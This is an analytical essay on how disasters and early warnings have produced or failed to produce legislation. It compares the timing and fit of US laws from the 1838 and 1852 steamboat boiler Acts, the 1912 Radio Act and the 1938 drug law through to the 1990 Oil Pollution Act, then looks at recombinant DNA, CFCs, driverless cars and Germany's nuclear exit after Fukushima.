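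Carpenter and Cavers appear to disagree about whether the FDA had long wanted the power to approve drugs in advance. Asterisk reports that the agency had been pushing for this authority before 1937. Cavers recalls that the drafters of 1933 were told to keep the FDA as a policing body that acted after an offence, and he thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing scheme. Both may be right if officials wanted the power but did not think it worth asking for. None of the main versions of the bill before the deaths required advance approval, which supports Cavers on what was politically possible. Cavers concedes that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. In May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's short bill on new drugs without debate.

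The deaths removed opposition to the bill's provisions on untested drugs, but they gave apple growers no reason to back down. Six months after the deaths, the growers persuaded a majority of the House committee to let any federal district court block a regulation. Wallace thought this so damaging that he preferred to keep the 1906 law. The House passed the bill with this provision on 1 June, and the conference between the two chambers later softened it. The FTC also won its dispute and kept control of advertising.

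The general public was probably not much involved either. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. The pressure came mainly from members of Congress and from people already following the issue, such as the women's organisations that had lobbied for years. The FDA records that a Senate resolution of 16 November 1937 ordered a full account of the deaths, which gave Wallace's department the chance to write the official version.

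### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1938 Act was still in force when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to clear it without better evidence of safety. In November 1961 a German doctor publicly linked the drug to birth defects, and Merrell later withdrew its application. At least 10,000 children in Europe were affected, and the FDA identified 17 American cases.

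Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since December 1959, mainly because of its prices. The bill he introduced in April 1961 would have controlled prices and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Industry lobbying had held it back, according to the news site Capital & Main, and by the summer of 1962 it was in trouble.

Morton Mintz's profile of Kelsey, published on the front page of the *Washington Post* on 15 July 1962, was based on details leaked by staff of Kefauver's own subcommittee. Carpenter calls the story "a carefully timed leak". The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* also reports that Kefauver alerted the press to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments unanimously.

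By July, the public had been able to learn about the disaster for almost eight months, and Congress had not acted. That month, Americans got a domestic story with a named hero and a near miss. Kefauver supplied it because he already had a bill, so in this case the bill helped produce the alarm that led to the law.

The final law left out the price controls Kefauver had wanted. It required "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it introduced controls over clinical trials and quality standards for manufacturing. Companies also had to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

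### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

By early 1989 Congress had spent fourteen years on an oil spill bill. Walter Jones, the North Carolina congressman who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, recounted this history with some exasperation in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989). Four federal statutes covered different kinds of spill, each with its own limit on what the owner had to pay, and many states had their own laws. Under the main federal statute, the owner of an ocean-going ship had to pay no more than $150 per gross ton in clean-up costs. In June 1989 the statute's federal clean-up fund held $7.3 million.

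The Ford administration proposed a single national system in July 1975. Jones's committee approved a version of it in every Congress from then on, and the House passed a version in five of the seven Congresses that ended before the spill. The House margins were wide, at 322 to 59 in 1977 and 288 to 11 in 1980. The Senate passed its own bills in 1978 and 1986. The two chambers could not agree, mostly because the House generally wanted federal law to override state liability laws and state clean-up funds and the Senate did not. The offer of a uniform national rule, which had won over American carmakers, held up the oil spill bill.

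Other obstacles were temporary. In 1980 supporters attached the oil provisions to the Superfund bill, which was moving quickly after Love Canal, but negotiators dropped them in exchange for a promise of quick action in the next Congress. Republicans then won the Senate, so the people who had made the promise were no longer in charge. The Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984. In 1986 Congress passed the tax to pay for the new fund, on condition that it pass the rest of the scheme by September 1987, a deadline it later extended to the end of 1990.

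Large spills happened throughout these years, but Congress did not pass a comprehensive law in response to any of them. The Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976, the Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million off France in 1978, and a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, released at least 125 million starting in June 1979.

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil along the coast of Alaska. Jones had introduced that year's bill on paying for spills eight days earlier, according to the official timeline of NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency. That June, three more spills occurred in American waters within 24 hours. House leaders then decided to widen the bill to cover preventing and responding to spills as well.

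Even so, the law took nearly 17 months. The Senate passed its bill on 4 August 1989 and the House on 8 November, but negotiators then made little progress in reconciling the two. The following June, Crow (1990) suggested in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. The negotiators reached agreement on 26 July. Both chambers approved it unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August.

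The House had given way on the question that had long blocked the bill, and the *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* left states free to impose stricter liability than the federal government did. It also created a fund that could pay up to $1 billion for one spill and required new tankers to have double hulls. For large tankers, it raised the basic limit on liability to $1,200 a gross ton, according to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. For a ship of 95,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit rose from $14.25 million under the old main statute (95,000 × $150) to $114 million under the new Act (95,000 × $1,200). The first two years of cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez cost more than $2 billion, so the new limit would still have covered only a small part. The limit does not protect an owner guilty of gross negligence.

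### Three measures of speed

The table gives the dates for the four laws. The first three rows involve some judgement, especially the choice of a first credible warning.

| | Radio Act | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Drug amendments | Oil Pollution Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | November 1906 | 1927 | December 1959 | March 1967 |
| First serious bill | After June 1910 | 12 June 1933 | April 1961 | July 1975 |
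| Triggering event or story | 15 April 1912 | 11 October 1937 | 15 July 1962 | 24 March 1989 |
| Law signed | 13 August 1912 | 25 June 1938 | 10 October 1962 | 18 August 1990 |
| **Event-to-law time** | 120 days | 257 days | 87 days | 512 days |
| **Bill-to-law time** | Up to 26 months | 5 years | 18 months | 15 years |
| **Warning-to-law time** | 5 years 9 months | About 11 years | 2 years 10 months | 23 years 5 months |

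The warnings are, in order, the Berlin convention, the popular consumer protection book *Your Money's Worth*, Kefauver's first drug hearings, and the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon off Britain. For radio, the bill-to-law time is a maximum because it runs from the day the 1910 Act passed.

The four laws rank in the same order whether the time to enactment is counted from the event, the bill or the warning, with the drug amendments fastest and the Oil Pollution Act slowest. This counts against the idea that a long-prepared bill speeds things up. A bill that has been around for fifteen years may be well drafted, but it has probably also been held up by a dispute that nobody has been able to settle, and a disaster does not settle it immediately. Four cases are thin evidence, though, and the order depends on the starting dates. If the thalidomide count began with the German revelations of November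 1961, the event-to-law time would be more than ten months, and the drug amendments would drop from first to third on that measure.

### Did the disaster cause the law or release it?

One view is that the disaster caused the law. Another is that Congress had a nearly finished bill and the disaster only opened the policy window for it. If the second view is right, the statute should closely resemble the bill that was pending the day before the disaster, and some law should have been likely even without it. If the disaster did more, the statute should contain provisions that no earlier bill had, or the people who had blocked the bill should have given up something important.

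The Radio Act fits the rival view best. Congress already had radio bills before it and a newly ratified treaty to carry out. The sinking of the Titanic made the matter urgent and probably strengthened the demand for constant listening, but the main ideas came before it.

The evidence on whether the deaths caused the 1938 law is mixed. The rule on new drugs came directly from them, as even Cavers says, though he otherwise stresses how likely a law was. But the dispute that had stopped the bill in 1936 was about advertising, and it ended in March 1938 for reasons unrelated to the elixir. Supporters of the FTC had settled it by writing special powers over food and drug advertising into a separate bill, which became the Wheeler-Lea Act. With that dispute over, Congress might have passed a food and drug law in 1938 even if nobody had died, but companies could still have sold untested drugs under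 it.

For 1962, the rival view explains most of the law's content, since Kefauver's bill already required proof of effectiveness before the leak. It explains the timing less well, because the bill was losing support and only the thalidomide story seems to have reversed that. The disaster also affected what Congress left out. The price controls that had started the investigation had no obvious connection to the safety of babies, and Kefauver could not save them once that became the subject.

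The Oil Pollution Act is the hardest case to judge. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) credits public outrage over the visible damage with ending a "fourteen-year logjam". The House already wanted a law and had passed bills repeatedly, but before the spill it had never accepted a final text that left state liability laws alone, as it did in 1990. The spill probably made another failure too embarrassing for either side. The tax deadline at the end of 1990 also gave negotiators a reason to settle, although they had let an earlier deadline pass. NOAA's *It Took More Than the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2015) also credits the later spills, which sustained attention that might otherwise have faded.

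Overall, the disasters affected when Congress legislated and what particular provisions it passed more than whether it would ever legislate. Oil may be the exception, because seven Congresses in a row had failed to pass a law and nobody can be confident that the eighth would have passed one without a disaster.

### When the remedy did not fit the harm

A bill that is ready when disaster strikes was written for an earlier problem, so its provisions may have little to do with the new one. The clearest example is the 1962 requirement that companies prove their drugs effective. Thalidomide would have passed that test, because it was an effective sedative. The danger was to the foetus, and Kelsey had kept the drug off the market using the safety rules of 1938. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, stresses that thalidomide never got through the older, less demanding system, and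 that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as everyone else. But Helen Taussig, the Johns Hopkins cardiologist who publicised the danger to Americans, was convinced that the American system would have let the drug through.

The FDA's official explanation for the effectiveness rule is that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. This argument has merit, as Cavers had shown with Banbar, a horsetail weed extract sold to diabetics. It was harmless in itself, but a patient who took it instead of insulin would die. The argument has nothing to do with thalidomide, however. The controls on clinical trials fitted that case much better, because the American victims were exposed through samples that Merrell had given to doctors. Yet the effectiveness rule had far larger consequences, which economists still dispute.

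The other laws have similar gaps. The Titanic inquiries focused on the captain's conduct and the shortage of lifeboats, and the Radio Act addressed neither. It did require every amateur to be licensed, although amateurs were not the reason the Californian's operator missed the distress calls. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Federal Regulation of U.S. Airwaves Begins* points out that the licensing rule, meant to protect emergency messages, later shaped broadcasting, which hardly existed in 1912.

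Alaska already had what the oil bill had centred on since 1975, a compensation fund. The existing fund, for oil from the Alaska pipeline, held nearly $250 million and had never paid a claim. Exxon had spent over $200 million by mid-1989 without asking for money from it. A fund matters more when the spiller is poor or unknown. The double hulls and response plans that Congress added after the spill addressed the problems in Alaska more directly, though the negotiators also included a temporary ban on drilling off North Carolina, Jones's home state, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990).

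Of all the provisions in these four laws, the 1938 rule on new drugs best fit the disaster that prompted it, since a simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. Copeland wrote the rule in response to the deaths, and it was short enough for the Senate to pass on its own. It became part of an Act that was mostly about food, cosmetics and labels.

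## Warnings and accidents that did not bring a quick law

Congress passed a drug law 257 days after the first reports of the elixir deaths, but it took 36 years to pass an effective law against steamboat boiler explosions. Alarm about altered bacteria, the ozone layer and driverless cars led to a late law, a partial law or none.

### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the Washington near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year, Philadelphia's city council asked experts what to do. They recommended testing boilers and locking one safety valve so crews could not tamper with it. The council forwarded the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it.

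After the steamboat Aetna blew up in New York Harbor in 1824, a House committee wrote a bill, but it did not pass in the rush of other business. About 60 people died when the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis in 1830, and the House asked the Treasury to investigate. Steamboat owners refused to help. Nobody was sure why boilers burst. One popular theory was that the water inside turned into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, about $1,500 to find the cause. Its researchers, who finished in 1837, blew up boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as easily as a sudden one.

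Meanwhile, a House committee had drafted a fairly strict bill in 1832 that would have required boats to have a licence and inspectors to test each boiler every three months at three times its permitted pressure. But the committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate boats, and it did not push the bill. The historian John Burke blamed the delay partly on a belief that the Constitution barred such regulation. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, finds little evidence for this. The committee raised the constitutional question but quickly moved on, and nobody in Congress seriously argued the point in 1838 or 1852.

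In January 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat safety bill, but the House did nothing until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April, killing 151 people by one count and 136 by another. A similar disaster had happened on the Mississippi four days earlier. The bill became law on 7 July, 73 days after the *Moselle* explosion, which was faster than any of the four laws in the previous section. The law did little good. Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, federal judges appointed the inspectors, and owners paid them five dollars for each inspection. The Act did not specify what test a boiler had to pass, and according to Mashaw, owners could travel to whichever district had the most lenient inspectors. Negligent crew members could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but juries would not convict them.

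More explosions followed, and in 1848 the House received a new bill and a petition from St Louis asking for quick action. That year the Commissioner of Patents reported that no safety device would solve the problem, and he urged Congress to license engineers. The House finally passed a strong bill by 147 votes to 27 on 25 August 1852, and it became law five days later. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, explosions had by then killed more than 700 people in eight months. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, gives a similar number of deaths for the whole period from 1847 to 1852.

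The 1852 Act required yearly pressure tests, much as the 1832 bill had, and let official inspectors license engineers. East coast shipowners tended to oppose the bill, but western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections. Owners got Congress to drop an 1838 rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares explosion rates on western rivers before and after each law, using estimates of how many miles people travelled. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. In 1853, after the 1852 Act, there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 implied by the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 0.0022 against 0.0037, because boilers would have become safer anyway. The rate had already fallen from about 0.08 in 1825 to under 0.006 in 1851 as pumps,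 gauges and metalwork improved. The estimated effect of the 1852 Act relies on projecting the old trend forward, so it is less certain than the precise figures suggest.

Lack of agreement about what caused steamboat boiler explosions held back a law in the 1820s. By 1837 Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings, but it still passed a poor law, partly because it had no well-developed plan for choosing and paying inspectors. The Moselle disaster gave the House a reason to pass whatever bill was available, and that law made a better one less urgent.

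### Recombinant DNA

The alarm over recombinant DNA began among biologists, some of whom worried in the early 1970s that altered bacteria might escape and cause an epidemic. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers to postpone the riskiest experiments, and they did. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to continue the pause and follow safety rules in other work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines that banned six kinds of experiment and sorted the rest by danger. The more hazardous ones required laboratories with airlocks, and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

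The scientists thought Asilomar would reassure people, but newspapers ran scare headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. He complained that the participants were making public policy "in private", and his 1975 bill for a commission to study such advances failed, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to convert an old building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a laboratory for fairly risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that researchers might create an incurable disease or "even a monster". Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused the work while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council let it resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

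*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that Congress considered sixteen bills and held twenty-five hearings in 1977. A Senate committee approved Kennedy's new bill, which would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine offenders. None of the sixteen bills reached the floor. Members introduced two bills in 1978 and none in 1979.

New evidence weakened the case for a law. Most experiments used a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, *E. coli* K-12. In several studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of these bacteria, all of which died within days. Researchers took stool samples from 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. They also tried to make something dangerous by putting a virus's DNA into the bacteria and giving them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so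 less often than the virus alone would have. Critics replied that even this one combination created a new route of infection.

Scientists also lobbied hard. By April 1977, several who had first called for caution had decided the danger was much smaller than they had thought, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an account hostile to the push for regulation. In June, 137 delegates at a research conference wrote to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that scientists also feared a federal law that would let cities impose stricter limits or ban the research. Kennedy eventually withdrew his support for the bill. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the outcome to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others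 trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

Nobody had fallen ill, so the campaign for a law had no victims to point to. Its opponents were also harder for politicians to dismiss than a drug company, which a senator could accuse of greed. They were the scientists Congress depended on to tell it whether the research was dangerous.

### How a voluntary code can replace a law

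The NIH guidelines were already in force when Congress took up the issue seriously in 1977. Other federal agencies that paid for such research had adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress was left to decide whether the same rules should be compulsory for private laboratories, and fewer voters are likely to care about that than about whether experiments need safety rules at all. Sponsors also had to defend everything a statute would add, such as licences, inspectors and fines, and opponents could attack each addition.

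A code can also make legislation easier, because it gives lawmakers a text that specialists have already accepted. The few state and local laws on recombinant DNA mostly required people to follow the NIH guidelines.

Defenders of the scientists see the episode as sound self-regulation. The researchers raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, stopped the riskiest work and tested whether their fears were justified. The NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982 as the results came in, and Congress would probably have been slower to revise a statute. Morone and Woodhouse found that thousands of experiments had led to no known health problem.

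Critics see it as an escape from oversight. In their view, scientists discussed their doubts openly until outsiders threatened to regulate them, then united in opposition. The NIH both regulated and funded the research, so grant applicants had a reason not to annoy the agency. In June 1978 The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out that private companies could still do the experiments without any binding restrictions. It quoted Wald, a critic of the research, as saying that some of the field's pioneers sat on the boards of companies hoping to profit from it. The government ordered the NIH to add public interest representatives to its advisory committee only in 1978, when the controversy was already fading.

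Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest played some part but cannot be the full explanation, because the Atomic Energy Commission also both funded and regulated its field, yet scientists went on arguing about nuclear safety in public. They put more weight on biologists being able to test the risk in a laboratory, whereas nobody could test the worst reactor accident. The good safety record supports the scientists' judgement of the danger, but it does not show that the critics were wrong about oversight, because the tests never gave companies a reason to break the code. A code is more likely to replace a law safely if it covers everyone doing the work and outsiders can check compliance.

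### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not burn, are not poisonous and rarely react with other substances. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that because the gases were so stable, they would drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from the rays that cause skin cancer.

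Within about a year, balloon measurements and laboratory tests had confirmed the early steps of the theory, and even the industry accepted them. Manufacturers still wanted proof that ozone was disappearing, but direct measurement could not provide it. Ozone levels vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and most scientists thought they could not detect a loss until it reached about 5 percent. The American Chemical Society complained that limits on CFCs would be the first regulation based entirely on "an unverified scientific prediction".

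In 1977, without waiting for proof, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict CFCs in aerosols if it could "reasonably" expect them to endanger public health, and ordered further research. The law came a little over three years after the warning, without a disaster or an identifiable victim. The EPA banned most aerosol uses in 1978, although a National Research Council report had advised delay. American manufacturers had already begun to switch to other propellants, so they had less reason to fight restrictions.

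CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, because the available substitutes were toxic or flammable. When the EPA proposed a limit on total CFC production in 1980, it received about 2,000 formal complaints, many from a coalition of some 500 companies. In March 1982 the agency said it would soon propose regulations, but it never did. By then the threat also seemed to be shrinking. The National Research Council estimated in 1979 that continued use would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the ozone. Its estimate fell to between 6 and 12 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1983.

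In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third, a loss that computer models had not predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica had only just collected the strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible, and the scientists announced their findings two weeks after the signing.

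The ozone hole made the predicted danger seem immediate, but the industry had also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies, which faced possible limits at home, preferred an international agreement that would also bind their European competitors. Congress wrote a full phase-out into the Clean Air Act in November 1990, more than sixteen years after the original warning. Scientists had largely agreed on the cause by the mid-1970s, so the broader rules were delayed because there was no cheap substitute and no immediate victim, since nobody could trace a particular case of skin cancer to CFCs.

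### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died this way. Congress was already considering bills on driverless cars. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later.

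But these bills were written largely to help companies put driverless cars on the road. The House bill would have raised the number of cars each manufacturer could exempt from some federal safety standards from 2,500 a year to 100,000, and would have stopped states from setting their own design rules. Five Democratic senators had objected to the Senate bill a few days before the crash, partly on safety grounds, and Herzberg's death strengthened their case. The bill died when that Congress ended. Having a bill ready did not produce a quick law because the public was alarmed about too little regulation, and the bill would have loosened regulation in important ways.

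People also disagreed about who was to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

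Other responses came quickly. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within eight days, and the company reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family before the end of the month. The federal road safety agency relied on voluntary guidance inviting companies to publish their own safety assessments. In 2021 it used its existing powers to make them report crashes. None of the three Congresses from 2019 to 2024 passed a general law on driverless cars. In early 2026 a House subcommittee was considering a new SELF DRIVE Act, more than eight years after the House passed the first.

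### The missing conditions

| | Visible victims | Agreed cause | Suitable bill | Weak or divided opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1824–1837 | Yes, hundreds | Not until the tests of the 1830s | Partly; the 1832 bill had no committed sponsor | No; owners refused to cooperate |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | No | No; the harm was hypothetical | Several, but supporters disagreed | No; leading scientists opposed strict bills |
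| CFCs in refrigerators, 1980 | No | Yes, but not how much ozone would be lost | No; the EPA proposed a rule | No; about 500 companies organised |
| Driverless cars, 2018 | Yes, one | No; driver, software and company all shared blame | No; the bills mainly helped the industry | No; the industry and its critics wanted different laws |

Every case in the table faced strong opposition, but opposition alone cannot explain the delays, since drug companies and magazine publishers also fought the 1938 drug law. In the quick cases, the disaster usually made at least one important opponent give way. In these four, opponents or officials could offer something less than a broad law, such as research, guidelines, an aerosol ban or a halt to one company's tests.

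### When to act on a warning

The European Environment Agency examined long delays in acting on hazards in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume review (2001 and 2013). The first volume covered fourteen hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, and MTBE, which replaced lead in petrol. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The review recommended long-term monitoring and action to reduce harm once there were reasonable grounds for concern, even without proof.

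Most of the review's cases were hazards that proved real, so they cannot show how often warnings are right. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner partly addressed this by examining 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or false alarms. They judged only four to be unnecessary regulation, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. The other 84 warnings were not necessarily correct, since some were still in dispute and others concerned supposed hazards that governments had never regulated.

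*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies have often demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation, citing the debates on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress at tobacco hearings in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compares this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on artificial intelligence because they considered the technology's risks hypothetical.

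Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what companies may do. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which make companies test, record and report, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. Companies may fear that the reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the contents of the reports persuaded lawmakers.

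However, similar wording does not show that a demand for evidence is dishonest, and early warnings are often wrong. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that 500 supersonic airliners could destroy up to half of the ozone layer, while a Boeing scientist's revised estimate for a full fleet was 3.8 percent. Fears about recombinant DNA faded once researchers tested them. Morone and Woodhouse list many predicted catastrophes that never happened in the United States, but they argue that precautions helped prevent some of them, so a warning that people act on in time can later look like a false alarm.

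A warning can justify a rule even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a product would cause $1 billion of harm a year if a warning is right, and a rule costing $100 million a year would prevent all of it. The rule is worth having while scientists investigate if the warning has more than a one in ten chance of being right ($100 million ÷ $1 billion). If the rule cost $500 million a year, the chance would have to be better than one in two. Cheap process rules therefore need less evidence than more expensive bans, provided they reduce the harm or produce useful information.

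The 1977 provision on CFCs combined both kinds of rule by ordering regular research and letting the EPA restrict aerosols before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The steamboat law of 1838 shows how a process rule can fail. It required regular inspections and certificates, but inspectors had no standard to apply, and the Patent Commissioner's informants regarded the system as little more than a useless tax. It would have been more useful if Congress had required owners in 1824 to report every explosion and the condition of the boiler. Congress could then have collected information that owners later refused to give the Treasury's investigators.

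## One shock, several countries

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down over the next few days. Within four months, Germany passed a law to close all its reactors. Italians voted against building new ones, while France, Britain and the United States kept their reactors.

These countries all reacted to the same accident, so its severity cannot explain why they chose differently. This makes a comparison between countries stronger evidence than the history of a single law. The American drug law of 1938, for example, followed both a mass poisoning and the end of a long dispute over advertising, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened with only one of them. When several countries face the same shock, researchers can set aside what the countries had in common and look for causes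 among their differences, such as parties, elections, earlier laws and veto points.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a chronology from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. The limits allowed an average working life of 32 years. In December 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the ban on new plants but extended the lives of the old ones by about 12 years on average.

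Three days after the tsunami, Merkel's government suspended its own extension of reactor lifetimes for three months, and it soon shut the seven oldest plants. The lower house of parliament approved a complete exit on 30 June, and the upper house cleared it on 8 July, as *German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022* (2011) reported. The law cancelled the extension, restored the limits of 2002 and required the last plant to close by 2022. The event-to-law time was short, at 119 days from the tsunami, but most of the law's content dated from 2002.

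Expert advice on safety does not explain why Germany acted alone among the big nuclear countries. *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) compares official reports from Germany, France and the United States. Safety experts in all three countries blamed the disaster mainly on an extreme natural event that was unlikely at home. The American regulator's task force made twelve recommendations for safer plants but did not suggest closing any. The French regulator asked operators to protect vital equipment with a "hardened safety core". Germany's Reactor Safety Commission judged German plants much safer than Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy.

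Merkel also set up an ethics commission, which asked whether nuclear power was worth its risks and recommended giving it up within a decade. Hoffman and Durlak treat the commission's report as one of the causes of the exit. The report probably helped Merkel defend the decision, but the government had shut the seven plants before the commission started work. Supporters of nuclear power complained that she had created the commission to justify a decision she had already made, and Hoffman and Durlak think this is partly true.

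The timing of a state election mattered more. Merkel's party, the Christian Democrats, had long governed Baden-Württemberg and faced an election there two weeks after the tsunami. On 12 March about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain between two nuclear sites in the state. Campaigners had planned the protest before the accident, to oppose the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes. Merkel first told reporters that German plants faced no threat from such an earthquake or wave, but within days she said that the country could not simply carry on as before. Despite this shift, the Greens won control of the state.

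On average, Merkel's supporters turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, used online surveys of about 1,000 people each, who placed themselves on a scale from −5 (close every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The average for supporters of Merkel's party and its Bavarian ally fell from 1.46 in mid-2010 to −1.34 just after the accident. Meyer and Schoen estimated that 9 to 14 percent of these core supporters would have left if the parties had kept their old position. The parties' reversal won few new voters, since 72 percent of Germans polled in May did not find it credible.

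These estimates come from a simulation that assumes supporters would have kept seeing the parties as they had in 2010. Meyer and Schoen think the true loss would have been larger, because opponents would have campaigned on the issue. They accept that their data cannot show whether Merkel acted to save votes or because she had changed her mind.

### Why the other governments did not follow

Germany, with a strong second chamber and a coalition government, has more veto points than Britain. They hardly mattered in 2011, because most of the parties that could have used them already wanted to leave nuclear power. The lower house voted for the exit by 513 to 79, according to *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a summary by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). The only party that opposed it wanted a faster exit. The government had been the last important opponent, so the law could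 pass once it dropped its opposition.

Britain had fewer veto points but still kept its reactors. Both the Conservatives and Labour, then the main opposition party, wanted new ones, so no party that could replace the government offered voters an exit from nuclear power. In *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy*, Wittneben (2012) singles out Britain and Germany among the differing European responses and notes that people used the accident both to defend nuclear power and to question it.

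American support for building more reactors also fell, from 57 percent in 2008 to 43 percent after the accident, in a CBS News poll that Hoffman and Durlak cite. But protests were small, newspapers mostly ignored them, and neither major party campaigned to close plants.

The difficulty of closing reactors is another possible explanation. In 2010 they supplied 74 percent of France's electricity and 23 percent of Germany's, so an exit would have been far harder for France. But the United States and Britain kept their plants even though reactors supplied only 20 percent and about 16 percent of their electricity. Germany also had a substitute in renewable sources, which doubled from 10 to 20 percent of its electricity between 2005 and 2011. The companies that built them wanted a larger share.

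Hoffman and Durlak partly attribute Germany's response to its old ties with Japan, from the German lawyers who advised Japan in the nineteenth century to the wartime alliance. This is less convincing. The United States has had at least as close a relationship with Japan since 1945 but did not phase out nuclear power. Switzerland, which has no comparable history with Japan, also decided on a phase-out in 2011. A better argument is that German Greens could describe Japan as a high-tech country like their own, whereas people had been able to dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure.

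*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) followed twelve democracies for two years after the accident. It suggests that policy is more likely to change when intense protest matches public opinion and has the support of major political allies, and that protest is more likely to be intense where campaigners can use existing organisations and an existing debate. Germany met all these conditions, while in the United States opinion shifted but no powerful party backed the shift. The paper's claims are hypotheses for others to test, so Germany's fit does not independently confirm them. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on seven West European countries, similarly finds that mainstream parties changed their nuclear policies remarkably easily when government office was at stake.

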